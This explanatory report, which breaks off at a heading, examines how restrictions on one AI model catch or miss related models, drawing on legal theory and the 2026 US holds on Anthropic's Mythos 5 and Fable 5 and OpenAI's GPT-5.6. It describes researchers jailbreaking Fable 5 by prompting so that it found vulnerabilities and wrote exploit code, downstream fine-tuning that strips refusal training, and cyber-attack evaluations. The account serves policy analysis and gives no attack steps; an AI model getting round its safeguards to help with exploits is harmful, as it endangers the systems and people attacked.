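# When a restriction on one AI model also catches related models

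## What does it mean for a restriction to catch too many models?

A restriction on an AI model is a statute or government order that limits who may sell, export, host, download or use that model. Governments have begun to restrict particular models that they judge dangerous, as the United States did in June 2026. The developer of such a model usually also sells smaller and older ones, other firms adapt the model for their own industries, and the same model may run inside several products with different protections. Every restriction therefore needs a scope test to decide whether a given model falls under it. Over-inclusion means that the restriction catches models or products that do not pose the danger it was meant to address, and under-inclusion means that it misses some that do.

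### How one training effort yields many models

A language model consists mostly of its weights, which are numbers set during training. A program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Engineers estimate the total number of arithmetic operations, called the training compute, at about six per weight per token. A model with one trillion weights trained on fifty trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^26, operations. The finished weights are saved in a file, and anyone who has it can run and alter the model. If anyone may download the file, the model is called open-weight.

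Most of the computation is done by then, and further models need little more. To make a fine-tune, someone resumes training from the finished weights on a narrower body of text, such as contracts and court rulings, and saves the result as a new file. Training the trillion-weight model above on a little over three billion tokens of legal text would add about 2×10^22 operations, or 1/15,000 of the computation used in its original training.

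Whether a fine-tuned model is dangerous depends on what the extra training did. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that developers who modify someone else's model can raise its risks, even unintentionally, by improving its capabilities or weakening its safety features. For example, one company might train a model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a downstream developer might override that training. Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations and their number is growing, so a rule that covered all of them would burden many who add no danger.

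Quantisation produces a copy of a model with the same learned content. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and quantisation rounds it to 8 or 4. At 4 bits, the trillion-weight model's file shrinks from about 2,000 gigabytes to 500, and the model runs on fewer chips, usually with a small loss of quality.

Distillation transfers abilities from one model to another without copying any weights. A developer has a strong model answer many prompts, then trains a smaller model on the answers, and the smaller model picks up part of what the stronger one can do. The smaller model's training compute normally excludes the compute used to train the stronger one, so it is a poor guide to how much the smaller model inherited. Developers also train mid-size models without distillation, using much the same data as for their largest model. A mid-size model trained this way is cheaper and less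 capable than the largest model of its generation, and may take little from it beyond the training method and data.

A developer can also sell two products built on the same weights (a model's trained parameters). Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and user checks meant to stop misuse, and all but the refusal training sit outside the weights. The developer can therefore give some customers lightly filtered access and put the same weights behind stricter protections for everybody else. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its weights and architecture (the layout of the calculation), and a system as a model plus other components, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, the guarded version is the same model in a different system, so a ban on the model covers it, but a ban on the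 lightly filtered system may not.

Existing law gives limited help with this boundary. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in academic and official texts, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and the model definitions often just referred back to systems. They cite Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT as a case where the distinction between system and model mattered. The regulator acted against the service over personal data used in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may have remained in the underlying GPT-3.5 model.

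### An invented family of eight

A model family is a group of models that share weights, were trained on one another's outputs, or belong to the same commercial range. The family in the table is invented, and its figures are only there to illustrate the arithmetic. Later worked examples of rules use the same eight models.

| Model | Relation to the flagship | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
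| Flagship | – | 3×10^26 |
| Guarded version | Same weights, stronger safeguards | None added |
| Compressed copy | Same weights after quantisation, run without safeguards | None added |
| Mid-size sibling | Same range and generation, separate weights | 6×10^25 |
| Small sibling | Distilled from the flagship, separate weights | 4×10^24 |
| Hosted legal fine-tune | Flagship weights with further training for legal work, run on a hosting company's servers | 2×10^22 added |
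| Heavy fine-tune | Flagship weights with extensive further training by another firm | 1.2×10^26 added |
| Previous generation | The developer's older model, separate weights | 8×10^25 |

The wording of a scope test changes how many of the eight models it catches, even before anyone asks which are dangerous. Suppose a rule restricts every model with more than 10^26 operations of training compute. If that figure includes the compute used to train the weights a model started from, the rule catches five models: the flagship, the guarded version, the compressed copy, the legal fine-tune (3.0002×10^26) and the heavy fine-tune (4.2×10^26). If only new compute counts, the rule catches the flagship and the heavy fine-tune but misses a copy of the flagship that runs with no safeguards. The small sibling isn't caught under either reading, because its total of 4×10^24 operations doesn't include the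 flagship's training.

### Why rules catch too much and too little

Lawyers faced this problem long before AI. In 1949, Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek's article "The Equal Protection of the Laws" analysed when a legislature may treat groups of people differently. Justice Mathew of the Supreme Court of India drew on it in a 1974 judgment. He wrote that a reasonable classification includes everyone who is similarly situated with respect to the law's purpose and nobody who is not. His example of over-inclusion was King Herod, who had every boy born on a certain day killed because one of them was going to overthrow him. Whether a restriction is too wide therefore depends on its purpose. A rule against models that help write malware and a rule against models that help design pathogens could cover the same family but wrongly include different models in it.

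The issue in the case itself was under-inclusion. The state of Gujarat required employers to hand over wages that workers had left unclaimed for three years. The law covered all factories, but most other businesses only if they employed more than fifty people. Mathew was willing to tolerate such gaps because, he reasoned, legislation is usually experimental, nobody can foresee every evasion, and lawmakers may start with the part of a problem that seems most acute. Tolerating gaps makes more sense for unclaimed wages than for dangerous models. If a small shop keeps its unclaimed wages, the state can still collect from factories. But if a restriction misses a related model, someone who wants to misuse the restricted one can switch to it.

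In *Playing by the Rules*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) treated both errors, covering cases a rule shouldn't and missing cases it should, as a normal consequence of having rules. A rule attaches a consequence to a fact that makes some harm more likely. For example, a restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy diners, but the ban also excludes placid dogs and does nothing about noisy guests. A threshold of "more than 10^26 operations" has the same form. As the philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew explains in a review of the book, Schauer did not think such rules were defective. A counterexample raises the question of whether to keep or revise the rule, and often the rule is entrenched, meaning that it controls the decision even where the reason behind it does not apply.

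An official with an entrenched list of restricted models must refuse the guarded version even if everyone involved agrees that it is safe. The model can be allowed only through an exclusion, which the drafters wrote into the restriction in advance, or a removal, which is a later decision to take out a model that the restriction caught. There is a case for this rigidity. Schauer saw rules as ways to allocate power among decision-makers, and an official who may waive the list whenever its reason seems absent has in effect gained the power to rewrite it.

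The usual alternative to a rule is a standard, such as "no model that poses an unreasonable risk of aiding cyberattacks". In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) explained that a rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's is set afterwards, when someone judges what they did. Rules typically take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. When people can easily work out what a rule means for them, they are more likely to conform to it. This favours rules for model families, at least for fine-tunes, because every firm that modifies a model would otherwise have to interpret the standard itself. Some may be unable to do so because, as Williams and colleagues note, such firms may lack the access or information they need to identify the risks of their own changes.

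Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. Crude rules catch too many models because they lack detail, but a rule written in advance can contain exclusions for guarded versions or small fine-tunes. In *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (Kaplow, 1995), more complex rules control behaviour better, but they are harder for people to understand and for courts to apply, and some people choose not to learn them. A small firm might therefore miss an exclusion that applies to its model.

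### Schuett's requirements for AI law

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019) turned these concerns into a list of requirements for legal definitions in AI law. A definition must not be over-inclusive, a requirement he derived from the principle of proportionality, under which European Union action may not exceed what its objectives require. It must not be under-inclusive either, or the law will be ineffective. It must be precise and understandable for legal certainty and, in the United States, because courts can strike down vague statutes. As a matter of good legislative practice, it must also be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have, and flexible, so that it still works as technology advances.

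By these criteria, the term "artificial intelligence" is a poor way to define a rule's scope. Schuett found that existing definitions catch game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate. Some also miss dangerous systems. For example, a definition that covers only systems that achieve their goals leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians. He argued that leaving the courts to refine a vague term case by case changes only who has to solve the problem.

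His own proposal was to start with the risk and define scope by how a system is made, what it is used for, and what it can do. In his assessment, only a definition by use avoided over-inclusion, and all three left out some systems that should be covered. He therefore recommended combining them, for instance in a rule for facial recognition in law enforcement that applies only to systems based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Combining requirements this way reduces over-inclusion, but each added requirement can only narrow what the rule covers, so the rule may also miss more systems that it should catch.

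Applying the proposal to model families raises another difficulty. Schuett rated capability definitions as precise and practicable, with examples such as whether a machine can physically manipulate its surroundings, which is a yes-or-no question. But skill at finding software vulnerabilities comes in degrees, so someone has to choose a cut-off and test a fine-tune before anyone knows whether it is above that cut-off.

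### Two measures of error

Two fractions make it possible to compare scope tests:

- Over-inclusion = harmless models caught ÷ all models caught
- Under-inclusion = dangerous models missed ÷ all dangerous models

Suppose a restriction catches ten models, of which four are dangerous, and misses two other dangerous models. Six of the ten models caught are harmless, so over-inclusion is 60%. Two of the six dangerous models escape, so under-inclusion is 33%. If the government widens the test to catch those two models, and it also catches eight more harmless ones, under-inclusion falls to zero but over-inclusion rises to 14 in 20, or 70%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the two dangerous models could have done and how much people lose when the eight additional harmless models are restricted.

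The fractions depend on what counts as one model. If a thousand firms each make a harmless fine-tune of a restricted flagship, and the restriction covers fine-tunes, measured over-inclusion approaches 100% even though the rule is the same. In the invented family, each row of the table counts as one model. Counting models equally also ignores how much each error matters. Missing an open-weight model that anyone can download and alter is probably worse than missing a model on a monitored server, and restricting a harmless model with a million users is a greater loss than restricting one with ten. Both fractions also change with the cut-off for "dangerous".

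### Harmless models and harmless users

A restriction can cover exactly the right models and still stop people who would never misuse them. If it covers a single dangerous model with a million users, of whom a hundred intend harm, over-inclusion is zero when counted by models but 99.99% when counted by users. Schuett draws a related distinction between a regulation's material scope (what it regulates) and its personal scope (whom it regulates). He limits his argument to material scope because, he writes, personal scope deserves its own paper.

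The two problems also need different remedies. When a rule catches a harmless model, the remedy is to redraw the scope test or take the model off the list, which frees all its users at once. Individual licences would be clumsy here, because every law office with the legal fine-tune would have to apply for permission to use a model that should never have been listed. When a rule catches harmless users of a dangerous model, taking the model off the list would also free the users the rule is meant to stop. The remedy is to check users, through licences or vetted access, so that a hospital's security team can keep testing its own network. The guarded version falls between the two cases because its safeguards may include user checks. If they do, exempting it partly means trusting the developer to screen its customers.

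## What happened when the US restricted particular models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government held back new models by two developers within two weeks. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a binding letter about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's two products were a model and a guarded version of it, while OpenAI's launch consisted of a flagship model and two smaller ones. Officials did not publish a test in either case for deciding which related models to include.

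### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, which was released to the general public, had much stronger safeguards. It did not answer certain requests about cybersecurity and biology, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic routed those to Claude Opus 4.8.

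Three days later Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the transactions that needed a licence included sending either model abroad, moving it between foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, even an Anthropic employee. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it.

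Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

The letter restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. All its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained of having to recall a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks that shutting down access for everyone may also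 have served a political purpose.

A report about Fable 5 led to the restrictions. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to get past the model's safeguards through prompting. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. On the government's side, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An unnamed official quoted by Axios also said that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release (cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*).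 Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of what could go wrong if the model spread. He said the assessment work was the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body. BIS had not put the letter through the interdepartmental review that licence applications normally receive, and Kessler said it did not have to. In the exchanges that S&P Global reported,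 he cited no finding to explain why the restriction covered only these two models.

### Did Fable 5 carry the danger of Mythos 5?

Much of the case for restricting both models comes from Anthropic's own statements. The company says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that only the most skilled human experts match it. Fable 5 runs on the same weights, so only its safeguards keep that ability from the public. Anthropic also concedes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards) is probably impossible at present, and it expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour). An official who accepts all this has a reason to treat Fable 5 as dangerous too, especially in the first days after a bypass is discovered, when nobody knows how much else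 it unlocks. If the letter had named only Mythos 5, hundreds of millions of people would have kept access to a model with the same weights, even though someone had just bypassed its safeguards.

The case against the restriction depends on how badly the safeguards had failed. Fable 5 had several layers of them, including refusal training, monitoring, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A minor bypass might therefore unlock only behaviour within that margin, and Anthropic says this is true of every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and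 none found a universal jailbreak. Fable 5 also runs on servers that Anthropic controls, so the company can add a filter after someone reports a weakness, which it could not do for a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

Anthropic then tested whether the behaviour in the Amazon report was specific to Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from an earlier generation. Lutnick's letter covered none of them. Foreign users could have got this particular help from five other Anthropic models, or from a Chinese model to which a US licence requirement on Anthropic did not apply.

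People outside the company also doubted that the finding was serious. The R Street Institute quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed it and concluded that Amazon's researchers had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". HEAL Security reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

The retest is good evidence about the reported behaviour, though it comes from the company that wanted the restriction lifted. It is much weaker evidence about what Fable 5's weights can do. If Haiku 4.5 can reproduce one demonstration, that demonstration was a poor reason to single out Fable 5. But Anthropic says Fable 5's weights are capable of far more, so a better bypass could still expose abilities that Haiku 4.5 lacks.

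The size of the error therefore depends on which danger the letter was meant to address. If it was Mythos-level skill at cyberattacks, and the two products are counted separately, over-inclusion is 50% if Fable 5's safeguards hold, because one of the two restricted models doesn't pose that danger, and zero if they fail. If the danger was the behaviour in the exploit demonstration, at least ten models could produce it: the eight in the retest, Fable 5, and presumably Mythos 5, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards. The letter missed eight of those ten, so under-inclusion was at least 80%.

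In a letter of June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick which danger he had in mind and whether the capability of concern was unique to any developer or model (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

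Anthropic has since proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could learn it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first two, based on Anthropic's account of it. The scale could help officials decide when to stop treating a guarded version separately, provided someone other than the developer does the scoring.

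### Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. Its central passage, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained under the original restriction and had no customers for the next four days.

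| 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Other Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Selected partners | General public | Available |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers | Available |
| June 26 | More than 100 approved US organisations | No customers | Available |
| July 1 | Approved organisations | General public | Available |

Semafor called Fable 5 "a weaker version of Mythos". That is a fair description of the product, but the two models have the same weights. If safeguards are what make a version safe, the government should have released Fable 5 before Mythos.

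The order is easier to defend if the user's identity also counts as a safeguard. Officials could examine a list of 100 organisations but not the whole public. The exemption also covered the organisations' foreign staff, so Anthropic no longer had to sort individual users by nationality. Officials seem to have worried about who had access as well as about filters. Semafor reported that the US had expressed concern about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications provider.

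This reasoning justifies keeping Fable 5 from the public for a few more days, but it does not explain why the approved organisations could not have it. A bank on the list could give its foreign engineers Mythos 5 without a licence, but Anthropic still needed one before those engineers could use Fable 5, which had the same weights behind stronger filters. Anthropic's foreign employees were in the same position, even though Fable 5's filters were the ones that needed repair. Rozenshtein had warned on June 15 that a control on the weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

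The most likely explanation is that the letters listed products by name and the talks about each one moved at different speeds. People close to the negotiations told Semafor that the two sides were also moving towards releasing Fable 5. Nobody seems to have asked whether permission for the riskier version should automatically cover the safer one.

### The withdrawal of June 30

Four days later Lutnick lifted the restriction on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". He said BIS had evaluated the diversion risks the models "now" presented. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners in the United States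 and abroad.

The withdrawal came with conditions, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The conditions apply to the developer, and none sets a test score or other measured property that a model must have to stay off the list.

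Anthropic had also trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that, by its figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's retest. Users got the model back, but some of the over-inclusion had moved into the product itself.

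How much the new classifier contributed to the decision is unclear. Fox Business wrote at the time that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, weak safeguards are a poor explanation for the original restriction. The government can reply that its pressure produced a fix and a set of commitments in under three weeks, after a request to pause the release had failed.

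### Is remote access an export?

Lawyers disputed whether Lutnick had the power to do this. Export law clearly covers sending a controlled item abroad. It also covers a "deemed export", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. But when someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on a server and only text crosses the border. The dispute is about whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting or releasing the model.

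Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is probably not an export. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that these opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export control. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power, although legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

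Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation. If foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to train their own, then access gives away part of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet sharing object code is still not a deemed export. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not make a conversation with Fable 5 a deemed export.

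Rozenshtein was more willing to find a plausible legal basis. He distinguished three things that the government might be controlling, and the choice among them also determines which relatives a restriction reaches:

- **The weights.** A control on weights would cover Mythos 5 and Fable 5 equally, because they have the same ones. But it would affect only people who can obtain the weights, such as Anthropic's foreign employees, and would leave ordinary users alone.
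- **The outputs.** Some answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use something already under export control, such as software for cyberattacks. This approach would spare Fable 5 as long as its filters worked, but it would cover a small model like Haiku 4.5 whenever it gave the same answer.
- **Access to the running model.** A control on access covers whichever services the government names, whatever anyone asks them. Rozenshtein thought that Commerce would have to justify such a ban as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient.

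Lutnick's letter took the third approach. It named two models and, as Harvard Law Review points out, did not mention individual outputs or say which controlled items the models could help produce.

The letter also applied more broadly than the regulation behind it. The regulation concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the licence requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but describes the extension to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, as unprecedented. The firm suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control based on them, so that all developers would know where the threshold was.

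Legion LegalTech, a US company with developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23 in a case that might have settled some of these questions. The company was building Fable 5 into its products for drafting and managing legal cases. It asked the federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models and that all frontier models could identify vulnerabilities.

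Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the dispute was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on these arguments, so the government remains free to use the same reading of the law again.

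### Would the letter have reached a Fable 5.1?

The licence requirement applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as quoted in Harvard Law Review. That phrase contains nothing about successors, fine-tunes or other derived models. Read literally, it would not have covered a hypothetical Fable 5.1 released while the restriction was in force.

The literal reading would be weakest if Fable 5.1 had the same weights and only new filters, because Commerce could say it was still Fable 5 under another label. Anthropic's conduct fits that view, since it built a new classifier during the shutdown but did not relaunch the altered product until BIS withdrew the controls. If Anthropic had trained the weights further, it could have argued much more convincingly that Fable 5.1 was a different model and needed no licence.

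Even a successful argument would have gained little time, because BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter, without advance notice or public comment. It had just done so three days after a launch. Naming exact versions works as a scope test when one developer controls every copy and officials can send it another letter the next day. It would work far less well for an open-weight model, because anyone could alter the weights and rename the result, and BIS would not know whom to write to.

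### The GPT-5.6 preview

When Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Ten days later, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had this time made a request before launch, instead of imposing export controls. Two White House bodies, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

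GPT-5.6 came in three sizes. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described Sol as the company's flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work, and Luna as a fast and affordable one. On June 26, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to all three. It had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that OpenAI's executives said they sent the government a list of customers and received feedback, and could not give details of how officials decided.

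Officials most likely asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 as a whole, knowing that it included the two smaller models, though OpenAI may have chosen to keep the three together. OpenAI's announcement introduces a preview of the whole series and says it is limited "at their request", referring to the government. Cybersecurity Dive gives the clearest sequence of events, reporting that OpenAI previewed Sol, Terra and Luna for federal agencies and that the government then asked it not to release the tools publicly. Axios also reported OpenAI as saying that it was limiting all three versions at the government's request.

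That answer relies almost entirely on OpenAI's account. The Axios source spoke only of "GPT-5.6", and no official has published the request, so it is unclear whether anyone named Terra and Luna or discussed releasing them separately. Officials may have treated the three models as one because they share a name. In OpenAI's naming scheme, the number identifies a generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are capability tiers that can each advance at their own pace. A request about "GPT-5.6" rather than "Sol" therefore covers all three models.

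Terra is the clearest candidate for over-inclusion. OpenAI said that it performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public, at half the price. If the two were equally useful to an attacker, restricting Terra only denied attackers a lower price, while legitimate customers kept paying the higher one. However, OpenAI was comparing general performance, and it also reported that all three new models improved strongly on a test of cyber skills when given more time to reason. OpenAI matched its safeguards to each model's capabilities, but the restriction on access was the same for all three.

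The government had a reasonable argument for a short hold on the entire series, because testers need time to find out whether a smaller model in it is safe. CAISI ran further tests with help from OpenAI's technical staff. On July 7 OpenAI announced a general release, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that all three models launched on July 9. The preview had lasted 13 days. A delay that short does customers little harm, but the case for including Terra and Luna in the hold would have weakened with every week that testers found no special danger in them.

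Officials and OpenAI described the government's role differently. In a memo that The Information obtained, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". As the preview was ending, a White House official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when, and how widely, to release their models. The official pointed to an executive order of June 2, which rules out mandatory licensing. If that account is right, OpenAI itself decided to hold back Terra and Luna.

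Kessler's testimony a week later makes that hard to accept. He told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reported that he also called the restrictions on Anthropic a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. Until such standards exist, a developer that wants to release a smaller related model while officials are still examining its flagship has to guess whether it will receive a letter.

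## How much of a model's danger do its relatives share?

Restricting a whole family because of its strongest member makes sense only if the relatives share its danger. A relative can inherit a model's dangerous abilities, the safeguards that contain them, or both. The evidence on smaller siblings is fairly good because developers test them before selling them, though most of it comes from those developers. Researchers studying fine-tuned, compressed or distilled copies have mostly used older, weaker models.

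### Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades models by risk. A rating of High calls for special safeguards, and Critical is the highest level. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol, Terra and Luna High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. OpenAI had never before rated the smaller members of a family High in any category. In biology, a High model can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. In cybersecurity, it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

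The biology rating rests mainly on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, with thresholds that OpenAI took from the performance of human experts.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Highest score in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 31% | Sol, 55.5% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | Sol, 43.5% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | Terra, 84.1% (refusals counted as correct) |
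| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | Sol, 48.0% |

OpenAI called the rating precautionary. Scores passed the threshold on three tests, but two of those tests may be too easy to distinguish between current models, and studies with people in real laboratories could still change the result. The shared rating also hides differences between the models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, read the card's charts as showing Terra about level with GPT-5.5 in biology and Luna substantially lower.

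The cybersecurity results show the order of the three models more clearly. OpenAI gave each one a Linux machine with common hacking tools and 63 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a program or server to retrieve a hidden string. It chose challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved. Sol solved 96.7%. Terra scored between GPT-5.5 and Sol, Luna between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and all three passed the threshold for High. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 known vulnerabilities that the model must turn into working attacks, Luna performed about as well as GPT-5.4, Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, and Sol did better than both.

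These results can be used to estimate whether the June hold on the GPT-5.6 family was too wide. The answer changes completely depending on which danger officials had in mind.

| Danger the hold was meant to address | Models that pose it | Over-inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability | Sol, Terra, Luna | 0% |
| More cyber skill than GPT-5.5, by capture-the-flag score | Sol, Terra | 33% |
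| More cyber skill than GPT-5.5, by ExploitGym score | Sol | 67% |
| Critical cyber capability | None | 100% |

A High capability rating is a weak reason for the restriction, because OpenAI had also given that rating to GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use. The official concern was reportedly a "Mythos-like" capability. If that meant matching Mythos 5, even Sol may have fallen short. thezvi guessed that Sol was about a third of the way from the best public models to Mythos 5. The restriction is probably easiest to defend if it targeted skill beyond what was already public. On that basis, the case for including Luna was weak and the case for including Terra was debatable.

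Outside testers disagreed about how much more capable even Sol was than GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Sol completed in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Irregular, a security company, found Sol's offensive abilities equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. Sol succeeded 28% of the time on Irregular's long attack scenarios, about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5. Neither organisation tested the two smaller models, nor did the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, so the public evidence about those models comes from OpenAI.

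### What a flagship's results can prove about its siblings

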